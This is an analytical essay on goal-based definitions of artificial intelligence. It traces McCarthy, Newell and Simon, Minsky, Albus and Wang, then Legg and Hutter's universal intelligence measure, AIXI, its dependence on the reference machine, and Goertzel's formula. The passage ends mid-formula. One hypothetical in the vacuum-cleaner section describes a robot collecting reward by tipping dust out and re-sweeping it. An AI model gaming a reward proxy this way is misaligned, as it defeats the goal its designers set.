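# Are definitions of artificial intelligence as the ability to achieve goals useful for research?

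## Goal-based definitions and how to judge a definition

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have never agreed on what "intelligent" means. Some define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. John McCarthy, a computer scientist and one of the field's founders, described it in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a question-and-answer article for laymen, as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He wrote that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence, in varying kinds and degrees, and that AI is the science and engineering of making intelligent machines.

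McCarthy presumably included the word "computational" to exclude things like strong legs and money, which can help a person reach a goal but have nothing to do with intelligence. That leaves the part of the ability that consists in processing information. His definition is goal-based, meaning that it rates a system's intelligence by how well the system achieves goals, whatever goes on inside it. Many researchers defend such definitions because they are practical. Whether that is a good defence depends on what the definition is for and what "practical" means.

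The idea is much older than McCarthy's article. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon shared the 1975 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, and used two versions of the idea in their award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, printed in 1976. They first wrote that we measure a system's intelligence by its ability to achieve "stated ends" despite the variations and difficulties of its task. A little later they described general intelligent action as behaviour "appropriate to the ends of the system" and adaptive to the demands of the environment, within some limits of speed and complexity. Someone has to state the ends in the first version, but the ends in the second sound like the system's own.

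Newell and Simon had a good reason to define intelligence by results. They wanted to propose a hypothesis about its causes, that a machine which stores and manipulates symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. They meant this as an empirical claim that could turn out false, so an observer had to be able to recognise intelligent action by its effects before looking for symbols inside the machine. If they had defined intelligence as symbol manipulation, half of the hypothesis would have been true by definition and therefore uninformative. This supports goal-based definitions whether or not the hypothesis was right.

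Marvin Minsky, another founder, defined intelligence more casually in *The Society of Mind* (1985), on a page that Smaill, in *Fundamentals of AI*, gave to students as an exercise. Minsky wrote that people usually use the word to mean "the ability to solve hard problems". An imaginary critic then asks whether coral reef animals are intelligent, since they build on a larger scale than the builders of the pyramids did. Minsky answered that they aren't, because they don't solve anything; they exploit procedures that evolution left in their genes. He also excluded evolution itself, because it is so slow and people also use the word to emphasise swiftness and efficiency. These answers take into account who or what found the solution and how fast, as well as the result. By the end of the page Minsky had moved to a different definition, in which "intelligence" is our name for whichever problem-solving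 processes we don't yet understand.

James Albus, a robotics engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, would have rejected that last formula. *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence* (Albus, 1991) argues that a definition meant to help in the search for a general theory must cover behaviour that we understand as well as behaviour that we don't, and must apply to everything from a thermostat to the most sophisticated computer anyone could build. Albus defines intelligence as the ability to act appropriately in an uncertain environment, appropriate action as action that raises the probability of success, and success as the achievement of subgoals that support the system's ultimate goal. Because the definition refers to the probability of success, a sensible action still counts as appropriate if it happens to fail, while a blunder that succeeds by luck does not.

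The field's standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, has a closely related idea, the rational agent. This is a system that picks whichever available action it can expect to do best on some performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. (Russell later revised his definition, over the question of where the goals come from.)

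Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers and found three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it has to do with the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. Their own one-sentence definition, which they also turned into a formal measure, refers to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The first two features fit all the wordings above, but the third fits less well, because McCarthy's sentence doesn't require breadth and Albus counted a robot that spot-welds car bodies as intelligent.

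Of the eighteen definitions that Legg and Hutter took from AI researchers, only Hideyuki Nakashima's addresses where the standard of success comes from. He defines intelligence as processing information properly in a complex environment. The system learns the criteria for what counts as proper as it operates, because they are not fixed beforehand.

Other definitions of AI are based on resemblance to humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a grid from Russell and Norvig's textbook that sorts the aims of AI by whether systems think or act, and whether they do so like humans or rationally. Goal-based definitions fall under acting rationally, while Alan Turing's 1950 test falls under acting like a human. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge can do no better than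 guess which is which. McCarthy called the test one-sided because he thought a machine that passes is certainly intelligent, but an intelligent machine might know too little about people to imitate one. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012), he objected to the word "imitate" because, in his view, what matters is the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism does them.

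### Agents, rewards and given goals

Most later discussion uses a few terms that a robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate. The vacuum is the agent, the system that acts. Its environment is everything it acts on and receives observations from, such as the carpet, the chair legs and the cat. Many times a minute, the vacuum receives an observation (a bump on the left, dirt under the brush) and takes an action (turn right, slow down).

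The manufacturer may also have built in a reward, which is a number the agent receives that rates its present situation. For example, it might get 1 point for each gram of dust and lose 5 points whenever it gets stuck under the sofa. A machine that learns will adjust its behaviour to collect more points over time. The reward is a proxy for the goal of a clean floor, and a machine can collect many points without achieving that goal, for example by repeatedly tipping its dust back onto the carpet and sweeping it up again.

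The clean floor is a given goal, meaning that someone set it before anyone assessed the machine's intelligence. This makes assessment easy, because researchers can run two machines in identical flats for an hour and compare the floors. They don't have to examine how the machines work inside or ask whether either one "wants" a clean floor.

Albus explicitly says that both the criteria of success and the ultimate goal come from outside the system. For machines, the designers, programmers and operators typically supply them. For animals, natural selection does, and the ultimate goal is to propagate genes. This is unobjectionable for a vacuum cleaner but stranger for living things. A squirrel presumably has no idea that it has genes, and a person's decision not to have children isn't stupid just because it fails to propagate theirs. A goal that is useful to an observer for judging an agent may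 have little to do with what the agent is trying to achieve.

### Two senses of "pragmatic"

People who like goal-based definitions tend to call them pragmatic, and the word covers two separate claims. The first, pragmatism *about success*, is that a definition of intelligence should count only a system's practical success. The second, pragmatism *about justification*, is that the only reason to adopt a definition is its usefulness, with no further question about whether it is the true one.

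A person can accept a goal-based definition without accepting that it is useful for research. Minsky's phrase about hard problems, taken at face value, defines intelligence by success. But Minsky defended it as a report of how people talk, not as useful for research, because he held that an author should use words as others do. A dictionary-maker could therefore accept the definition and consider its usefulness for research irrelevant.

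Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, comes close to the reverse combination. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, he says that there is no correct definition for researchers to find, only better and worse ones for guiding research, though the criteria below show that usefulness isn't quite his whole test. Yet his own definition, which rests on adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, doesn't require success. Wang counts the attempt to adapt as adaptation, so a system that adjusts sensibly to its past experience has adapted even if the future turns out quite different and the adjustment makes matters worse.

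Albus seems to have held both views, since he counted success toward intelligence and argued for doing so on the basis of what a general theory needs.

A definition of AI based only on useful results might still be a poor guide to research, so the practical defence needs a separate argument that the definition is useful for research.

### Working definitions and Carnap's criteria

Wang's paper also has the clearest account of how to have that argument. He distinguishes dictionary definitions from working definitions. A dictionary definition describes how people currently use a word. He thinks it is easy to give one for AI, which is whatever AI researchers have been doing. That is good enough for a journal reviewer deciding whether a submission is within the journal's scope, but it is useless to somebody starting a project, because AI researchers have been doing many incompatible things. That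 person needs a working definition, which a researcher adopts to direct the research. A working definition prescribes how to use the word, and it can depart from common usage without being mistaken.

Wang thinks that even if a working definition can't be mistaken, some are better than others. He borrows four criteria for judging them from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who set them out in 1950 before offering a definition of probability.

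- **Similarity to ordinary use.** A definition of intelligence must apply to an ordinary human being, or it has changed the subject. It must also leave room for animals, machines and extraterrestrials, so it can't rest on peculiarly human traits. And it mustn't be so wide that every sorting program qualifies, because most people don't call a sorting program intelligent.
- **Exactness.** The definition should draw a line between what is intelligent and what isn't, or, if intelligence comes in degrees, help to determine the degree. Explaining it by "mind" or "thinking" merely swaps one vague word for another. Mathematics helps, although a formal definition still needs interpretation before anyone can apply it to the world.
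- **Fruitfulness.** The definition should give research a clear objective and help with design decisions, above all the decision about which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to ignore. Ideally it also sheds light on old problems and marks AI off from neighbouring fields.
- **Simplicity.** Wang's reason for wanting this is modest: a simpler concept is easier to use.

A definition meets each of these criteria to some degree, and the criteria conflict with one another. Researchers also weight them differently, and Wang admits that the weights are subjective. At most, the criteria let researchers compare the proposed definitions. Such a comparison is not a proof, but it is enough to reject the claim that "any definition is as good as any other".

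### McCarthy's sentence against the criteria

On simplicity it does very well, being one short sentence of mostly ordinary words.

The definition fits ordinary use well in covering people and animals, and it would also cover a Martian, but it may be too broad. A pocket calculator achieves the goal of adding two numbers entirely by computation. Albus would accept that sort of consequence, since he wanted thermostats on the scale of intelligence, but Wang wouldn't. Wang adds that people generally don't call it intelligent to solve a problem by trying every possibility, even when that works perfectly. A defender can reasonably answer that intelligence comes in degrees and that the calculator has very little, but then the definition should help us measure how little.

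McCarthy's definition is weakest on exactness. It provides no way to weigh one goal against another, such as when comparing a program that plays superb chess with a dog that can find its way home, or to decide where the computational part of an ability ends. McCarthy knew this. He asked himself whether there was a solid definition of intelligence that didn't depend on relating it to human intelligence, and answered "Not yet", because we can't yet characterise in general which computational procedures we want to call intelligent. His answer suggests that he expected the eventual definition to concern procedures, which a goal-based definition leaves out.

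Fruitfulness is harder to judge, because we can't compare the actual history of AI with one that began with a sharper definition. McCarthy's approach frees researchers from copying people. They can study the problems that the world presents, and use methods that no human uses, or far more computation than any human could do. Wang's analogy is that anyone who confuses the goal of flying with the goal of flying like a bird will throw away many good designs. But he also blames the founders' "intuitive but vague conceptions" of intelligence, McCarthy's among them, for a field that can't agree on its objectives, its benchmarks or what counts as progress. This criticism seems overstated, because Wang himself observes that different problems usually need different theories and techniques, and that might have splintered the field whatever its founders had written.

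By 2007 chess programs played at grandmaster level, but McCarthy was unimpressed because they substituted huge amounts of computation for understanding. He wrote that competition and commerce had taken over computer chess, as if geneticists after 1910 had organised fruit fly races and bred flies to win them. Yet a program that wins at chess has achieved its goal, and nothing in McCarthy's definition of intelligence excludes winning by brute force. A researcher who used it as a working definition could have kept building such programs. McCarthy's criticism evidently drew on something more than his definition, perhaps an idea of efficiency or of the mechanisms he hoped to discover.

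These objections concern the word "achieve" and what counts as achieving a goal well. The other objection is that McCarthy's sentence leaves open what a goal is. The computer scientist Richard Sutton pointed this out in a 2016 note, which Matuschak summarises in *Rich Sutton*. The sentence also leaves out how a system comes to have one goal rather than another, or any goal at all.

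## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

A formula could be more exact than McCarthy's sentence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes one and argues that it captures machine intelligence "in the broadest reasonable sense". The formula comes from a mathematical theory of ideal agents that Marcus Hutter had already developed. Shane Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind.

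Legg and Hutter began by collecting ten definitions of human intelligence, nearly all by individual psychologists, and looking for what these had in common. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, wrote of practical sense and of adapting oneself to circumstances. David Wechsler, who devised a later one, wrote of acting purposefully and dealing effectively with the environment. Legg and Hutter found the same three features as in their larger collection: an individual facing an environment, success, and adaptation. Success presupposes a goal. Adaptation would be pointless if the individual knew the environment completely beforehand, so intelligence requires success across a range of environments. They therefore defined intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

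The derivation is sensible, but it depends on which definitions Legg and Hutter selected. They chose the ten because they saw a similar perspective in them, and dealt with other definitions afterwards. They dismissed Lewis Terman's, the ability to carry on abstract thinking, because it leaves "abstract thinking" undefined. A statement signed by 52 experts, which lists reasoning, planning, learning quickly and several other abilities, was harder to dismiss. Legg and Hutter replied that these abilities let people achieve goals, and that intelligence is the effect of the abilities. A psychologist who thinks that intelligence consists of the abilities themselves has no reason to accept this.

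Robert Sternberg's definition, one of the ten, refers to achieving "whatever it is you want to attain in your life", so the goals are the person's own. Legg and Hutter's definition no longer specifies whose goals they are, and in their formula the goals come from the environment.

### Building the formula

Legg and Hutter explain their set-up with a Two Coins Game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle, the player guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. The player keeps both coins if the guess is correct and gets nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, which they write as π (pi). The guess is its action, the fallen coins are its observation, and the dollar is its reward. The environment, μ (mu), is whatever tosses the coins and pays out.

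Mathematically, the agent is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. The environment is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. Neither rule specifies inner workings, so the agent could be a program or a person pressing buttons.

With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so an agent that always guesses 1 earns 50 cents a round on average. An agent that guesses at random earns about 33 cents. But if each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, 2 becomes the best guess, and an agent that keeps count and adapts its guesses will beat one that always guesses 1.

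The first term of the formula is V(π, μ), the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. Defining it takes some care, because agents can earn their rewards at different times. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after round 640 the explorer is ahead for good. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count.

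The usual solution is to discount, shrinking each reward by a fixed percentage for every round before it arrives. But somebody has to choose the percentage, and any choice limits how far ahead planning is worthwhile. Legg and Hutter wanted a single measure without such a setting, so they admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The Two Coins Game as they describe it doesn't qualify, because it pays a dollar at a time forever. A version with a prize of half a dollar in the first round, a quarter in the second and so on would qualify, and an agent that always guessed 1 would have a V of 0.5 in it.

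Legg and Hutter interpreted the "wide range of environments" as every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could work out. They considered this the largest reasonable set, since physicists know of no law of nature that falls outside it.

There are infinitely many such environments, so a plain average is impossible and some must count for more than others. The weights come from K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A long random string has a high one, because there is generally no way of producing it that is much shorter than writing it out. Each environment gets a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so that every additional bit of program halves the weight. The whole formula is

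Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

An agent's universal intelligence, Υ (upsilon), is the sum of its expected rewards in all environments, with each reward multiplied by the weight of its environment.

Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the data is preferable. An intelligence test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers and gives 58 as the next. They concluded that a good measure should reward agents, on average, for expecting simple patterns. They noted that simple doesn't mean easy, since even a very complicated environment can give the full reward whatever the agent does.

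### How the formula ranks agents

Legg and Hutter tried the formula on a few agents. An agent that acts at random scores low, though not zero, because some environments give rewards whatever the agent does. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does extremely well in the chess environment. But that environment is complex enough to have a small weight, and Deep Blue can't do anything else, so its total is very low too.

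They compared the random agent and Deep Blue with a simple learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record so far, and otherwise it acts at random. This agent would be hopeless at chess, but it can learn some pattern in many environments, so they ranked it above both. An agent that remembers the last two rounds ranks higher still, because it can learn, for example, to alternate between two buttons. One that also plans two rounds ahead will climb a playground slide for the ride down, while a shortsighted agent stays at the bottom and collects a small reward for resting.

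The arguments for these rankings are informal, but the rankings are plausible. They also address half of McCarthy's complaint about chess programs, because the formula penalizes a program for being narrow, though not for relying on brute force.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000, has the highest possible Υ. Before every action, it considers all computable environments that fit its history so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward across them. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K. Its top score is hardly independent support for the formula, since Legg and Hutter derived the formula from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations.

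Legg and Hutter also didn't want to give agents credit for luck. In one of their examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note for answering "Yes" and nothing for answering "No". By the thirteenth note, any intelligent person would be answering "Yes". However, the questioner will shoot anyone who answers "Yes" to that note. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might answer "No" and survive, but "Yes" was still the more intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

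The formula gives the right result here because its sum over environments favours the sensible player. The expectation in the definition of V isn't enough, since nothing in this game is random and the dim player does better in it. A game in which "Yes" always pays has a shorter program than one in which "Yes" pays twelve times and then kills, so it has a larger weight. Across all the games that begin with twelve payments, saying "Yes" should therefore earn more. Albus dealt with luck more directly, by putting the probability of success into his definition.

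### Where the goals are

The formula has symbols for the agent and the environment but none for the goal, although Legg and Hutter thought that an agent needs a goal. Their reason was pragmatic. An agent without an objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, they wrote, but nobody could observe its intelligence and it would have no practical consequence.

The agent also has to find out what its goal is. A designer could build the goal in, but then each agent would have only one. A tester could explain the goal in words, but this doesn't work well even with a dog. So Legg and Hutter used rewards, as dog trainers do, and added a channel through which the agent receives them. In a narrow sense the dog's goal is always to get more treats, though in a broader sense it is whatever the trainer gives treats for, such as rolling over. The agent's fixed goal is likewise to maximise reward,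 and it has to learn by experience what brings reward in its environment.

The environment determines when the reward arrives, so specifying an environment also specifies a goal. A Two Coins Game that rewarded wrong guesses would be a different environment, even with the same coins. The sum over environments is therefore also a sum over goals, in which goals with short descriptions count for more. This fills one of the gaps in McCarthy's sentence, how to weigh one goal against another, but every goal in the sum is still given to the agent.

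Legg and Hutter knew that having the environment supply the reward was artificial. Rewards for particular agents aren't part of the universe, and in humans the reward is internal, like the pain of touching something hot. But if the reward were inside the agent, a perfect agent with complete control over it would give itself the maximum for ever, which they compared to taking drugs. They conceded that a more accurate framework would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. A year earlier, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) had called this version "the most accurate framework". Both times they folded the goal system into the environment because that was sufficient for their purposes.

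For measurement they were right. The agent receives the same signals whether the reward comes from the environment or from a separate goal system, so its score is the same. Someone who wants to understand how a system comes to have goals loses more, because the part that would need explaining has disappeared into μ. Even the three-part version would only give it a place, without saying why the goal system rewards one thing and not another. (Weinbaum and Veitas later made the taking of goals for granted their main objection, and Sutton's account of goals raises the separate question of whether a reward can express every goal.)

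Later theorists have made AIXI less dependent on reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a more general utility function, which rates the agent's history of actions and observations. It also proves that an optimal way of acting still exists if the function is continuous. The goal no longer has to arrive through a reward channel, but somebody still has to give the agent its goal by choosing the utility function.

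### The look-up table and the Chinese room

A definition that ignores what goes on inside a system faces two well-known objections, from the philosophers Ned Block and John Searle. Block described a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every answer in a gigantic table, yet seems to have no intelligence of its own. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room, following a rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in reply to the ones that come in. To people outside, the room appears to understand Chinese, although nobody in it does.

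Legg and Hutter replied that what matters in practice is "how well something works". An agent with a very high Υ can solve a huge range of problems, and they don't care whether it does so with a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. In response to Searle, they argued that if understanding affects performance, then Υ partly measures it, since Υ covers performance in all well-defined situations, and that if understanding doesn't affect performance, it has no practical importance. They said the same of consciousness, emotion and free will, but added that they weren't denying that these exist.

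A look-up table can score well despite the wide range of environments in the measure. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a table can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. The paper's version of the measure discounts later rewards, so an agent can copy AIXI's actions from a table for enough rounds and then do anything, because hardly any reward is left to win. If the agent could receive ten different signals in each round, a table that covered a hundred rounds would need about 10^100 entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could fill it in, either, because AIXI's choices aren't computable in general. But such a table exists mathematically, and under the definition it is almost as intelligent as any agent can be.

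Is that an acceptable consequence? It is for someone who wants a powerful machine and nothing else. It fits ordinary use badly, because most people would say that whoever compiled the table was intelligent and the table wasn't, much as Minsky denied that coral animals are intelligent. It doesn't help much with research either. A researcher who has to choose between a compact learning algorithm and a larger table gets no guidance from Υ, provided that both perform equally well. Legg and Hutter accepted this. They called efficiency a key goal of AI but kept it out of the definition, on the ground that a rat with human-level problem-solving wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. (Ben Goertzel's definition does count resources.)

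Searle asked whether performing well means that a system understands, and Legg and Hutter replied that people who build machines needn't care. That reply is a reasonable statement of Legg and Hutter's aims, but it can't show that Searle was wrong, because it doesn't address his question.

Both replies also have a practical problem, unrelated to consciousness. They depend on knowing the agent's Υ, which we never do. We can only test an agent in a finite number of environments and guess how it would do in the others. That guess depends heavily on how the agent works, so even someone who cares only about performance has a reason to examine how it works. An agent that passed the test by looking up stored answers will probably fail when the questions change, while one that learned the underlying pattern may well continue to succeed. Legg and Hutter made this point themselves, against researchers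 who wanted to assess machines with human IQ tests. Such tests rely on the assumption that the person taking them isn't merely a collection of special-purpose algorithms for answering IQ questions. A computer could be just such a collection, and could get a respectable score while being next to useless for anything else.

### Dependence on the reference machine

K(μ), the length of the shortest program for an environment, depends on the language the program is written in. The formula therefore needs a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program and sets the language. Much can depend on the choice of machine, as an invented example shows.

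Suppose only three environments exist. Agent A, a specialist, scores 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the other two, while Agent B scores 0.6 in all three. On one reference machine, the environments have complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. On another, the first environment's complexity is 1 bit instead of 2.

| | A's score | B's score | Weight on first machine | Weight on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
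| First environment | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.25 (K = 2) | 0.5 (K = 1) |
| Second environment | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.125 (K = 3) | 0.125 (K = 3) |
| Third environment | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.03125 (K = 5) | 0.03125 (K = 5) |
| **Total for A** | | | **0.241** | **0.466** |
| **Total for B** | | | **0.244** | **0.394** |

B is slightly more intelligent than A on the first machine, but A is clearly more intelligent than B on the second. The agents and environments are the same in both cases.

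Legg and Hutter knew about this weakness. They pointed out that it is limited, because any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, so changing the machine alters K by at most the interpreter's length. But each bit of difference in K changes a weight by a factor of two, so a 20-bit interpreter would allow some weights to change by a factor of about a million. They expected the choice among simple reference machines to make little difference for highly intelligent machines. In the same list of properties, they described universal intelligence as objective and independent of any subjective criteria.

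Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that the dependence has no limit if one is free to choose the machine. They constructed an environment in which one first action leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever, and any other leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever. They then chose a reference machine that makes this environment so simple, compared with the others, that it has almost all the weight. An agent that happens to start with the right action gets nearly the maximum score, and an agent that starts with a wrong one gets nearly zero, whatever else it can do.

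Since they could decide which action leads to heaven, they could make AIXI's score as close to zero as they liked. They also proved that any computable way of behaving, even doing nothing, is almost maximally intelligent on some reference machine.

In a third result, Leike and Hutter considered an AIXI that itself uses a bad machine to judge which environments are likely. They gave it a strong prior belief that it will go to hell as soon as it departs from some arbitrary routine. As long as the routine brings in a little reward, this AIXI never departs from it, so it never learns that the belief is false. If the routine is a bad one, the agent's score on an ordinary machine can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. This is also why the choice of machine matters more for acting than for predicting. A program that only predicts a sequence sees the next item whatever it guessed, so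 it makes only a limited number of additional mistakes, while an agent may never see the evidence that would correct it.

Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. In practice, nobody would choose one of these machines by accident, and Leike and Hutter say we should regard them as unnatural. But they couldn't say in general what makes a machine natural. One earlier attempt to single out natural machines had failed mathematically. Another idea is to accept a machine only if it and some trusted machine can each interpret the other with a short program, but this just moves the problem to choosing the trusted machine.

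The spectacular reversals are contrived, and intuitive judgement would exclude them. The reversal between A and B is not contrived, because two ordinary languages can easily differ by one bit. Any sensible change of machine would probably preserve large differences in Υ, such as that between a random agent and a competent learner, but it probably wouldn't preserve small ones. Most comparisons in research involve small differences, because they are between an algorithm and a slightly better one.

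According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), AIXI's failure to learn to act optimally becomes less serious if AIXI explores more, for instance by acting for a time as if one randomly chosen hypothesis about its environment were true. This helps an agent that started with bad assumptions, but the agent's score still depends on the reference machine.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects to the weights themselves, because an agent's performance in environments with a complexity below 100 bits almost completely determines its score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of ordinary text. On most simple reference machines, tasks such as running a hospital or proving a hard theorem would need a much longer description, so they would count for practically nothing. A defender can say that the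 measure is meant to detect general ability, which an agent would also use on complicated tasks. That may be true, but the formula itself gives almost no credit for doing those tasks.

### Has the definition been fruitful?

Legg and Hutter's formula leaves the choice of machine open, but is otherwise far more exact than McCarthy's sentence. This exactness has been useful because it let Leike and Hutter prove damaging theorems about the definition, whereas McCarthy's sentence is too vague for such proofs. One theorem undermined an earlier argument for AIXI, that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This is true of AIXI, but Leike and Hutter showed that it is also true of every other agent, including useless ones.

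Legg and Hutter offered a definition of intelligence, not a test, and they rejected the idea that a definition should be easy to apply. They compared intelligence to randomness. If we defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of statistical tests, somebody could construct an obviously regular sequence that passed them all. They argued that it is better to define the concept as strongly and cleanly as possible and then keep improving the tests. This complicates the usual practical defence of goal-based definitions, because their definition counts only practical success, yet nobody can calculate its value for a real machine.

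Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a test that approximates universal intelligence, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient or AIQ. As the reference machine they used BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and added an instruction for writing a random symbol. Their software strings BF symbols together at random and runs each resulting program as an environment, with rewards between −100 and +100. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, so simpler environments count for more and no one has to compute K. The software discards programs that run for too long. A random bit determines whether all the rewards in an environment are reversed, so an agent acting at random gets an AIQ of zero.

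They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In the longest trials, of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked as they had expected. From worst to best, they were a random agent, an agent that only tracks the average reward for each action, three increasingly refined versions of Q-learning (a standard method of learning from reward), and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. MC-AIXI's score rose consistently when it had more time to search for good actions. Letting it build larger models of its environment helped only up to a point.

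Legg and Veness also made small changes to the machine, such as giving it more symbols or reversing the order of observation and reward, and got qualitatively the same results. This is modest evidence that the measure gives sensible results on a natural machine. They acknowledged that BF was a single data point, but took some hope from its being the first and only machine they had tried.

Two things weaken the result further. The test confirmed an order that the researchers already believed in, so they learned little new about the agents. MC-AIXI also lost its lead in shorter trials because it learns slowly. Trials have to end at some point, and the choice of when to end them also determines how much later rewards count. Legg and Hutter had excluded this choice from their definition, but the test requires it.

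José Hernández-Orallo, David Dowe and colleagues had been working on related tests, some of which predate the formula. The C-test of 1998 consists of letter series like those in IQ tests, such as "a, d, g, j", where the answer is "m". Its difficulty levels are based on a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that also accounts for running time and, unlike K, is computable. Legg and Hutter called the results from human test-takers intuitively reasonable. Their main criticism was that test-takers only watch and predict a sequence, while success in the real world requires being "more than an insightful spectator".

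In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed a universal test that would apply equally to people, machines and extraterrestrials. In 2011 members of the group used an interactive version to compare humans with tabular Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm. This version used small worlds with three, six or nine states, in which the good and bad states followed a fixed random path. Legg and Veness report that the humans did no better than the algorithm.

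This is an awkward result for any test of intelligence. Wang's first requirement for a definition of intelligence was that it should apply to an ordinary human being. Legg and Veness objected that the test's worlds depart significantly from the original measure, and suspected that their simple random patterns suited algorithms better than people. They may be right. But Legg and Hutter had already wondered in 2007 whether humans, with their specialised brains, might have less universal intelligence than some learning algorithms. If a low human score wouldn't count against the measure, it is hard to say what would.

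Recent work uses the theory mainly as a reference point. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss how AI might develop beyond human level. Legg and Hutter are both among the 14 contributors, most of whom are at Google DeepMind. The team places "Universal AI", the ideal that AIXI represents, at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence, and says that this gives its discussion some formal grounding. But it describes superintelligence informally, as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. It assesses the pace of progress using trends in computing power and combined results from ordinary benchmarks, rather than Legg and Hutter's formula.

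A descendant of the C-test is used in practice as a measure. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, wanted test questions whose difficulty can be known before any person or machine has solved them. In his new test, the task is to continue sequences such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", where the pattern is Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. The reference machine is now a large language model. To estimate an item's difficulty, he takes the shortest instruction that makes the model produce the right continuation, measures how improbable this instruction is under the model, and adds an allowance for the amount of text the model has to generate.

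He gave the first set of questions to twelve language models. Performance fell as the calculated difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79, and the models' estimated abilities correlated at 0.76 with an independent index that combines many benchmarks. Twelve models are a small sample, but this is better evidence of usefulness than a ranking of six simple algorithms in the expected order.

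To build his test, Hernández-Orallo gave up two of Legg and Hutter's ambitions. They had hoped to free the measure from any particular species or culture, but he fixes the reference machine by training on human culture. He presents this as an advantage because the difficulty of an item then reflects what humans find natural. His test also has no environment to act in and no reward to collect. It uses the mathematics of simplicity behind Legg and Hutter's weights, but not the part of their formula that concerns achieving goals.

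## Goertzel's pragmatic general intelligence

Ben Goertzel also tried to bring universal intelligence closer to real minds, long before Hernández-Orallo's new test, but he kept goals in his measure. Goertzel is an AI researcher who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for systems that aren't limited to a narrow set of tasks. He defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments".

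Goertzel turned this phrase into two formulas in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). He wanted them to fit humans and practical AI systems, which have some general ability but specialise in particular goals and environments. Goertzel and Monroe later pointed out in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* that people are much smarter in three-dimensional space than they would be in seventeen dimensions. Goertzel called his first measure "pragmatic general intelligence". It is pragmatic in that it counts only what an agent achieves, but he seems to have chosen the word mainly to mean "realistic".

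### Separating goals from environments

Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, a review of his own earlier work, restates the formula. In slightly simplified notation, it is

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) γ(g, μ) τ(g, μ, T) V(π, μ, g, T)

The agent's pragmatic general intelligence, Π(π), is a sum over all combinations of an environment μ, a goal g and a time interval T.

- V(π, μ, g, T) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ if it has goal g throughout the interval T.
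- ν(μ) (nu) is the weight of the environment.
- γ(g, μ) (gamma) is the weight of the goal in that environment. Putting out a fire might have a large weight in a kitchen and almost none in a swimming pool.
- τ(g, μ, T) (tau) is 1 if it makes sense to assess the goal over an interval of that length, and 0 if it doesn't. An hour is a sensible time for cleaning a flat, but a tenth of a second isn't.

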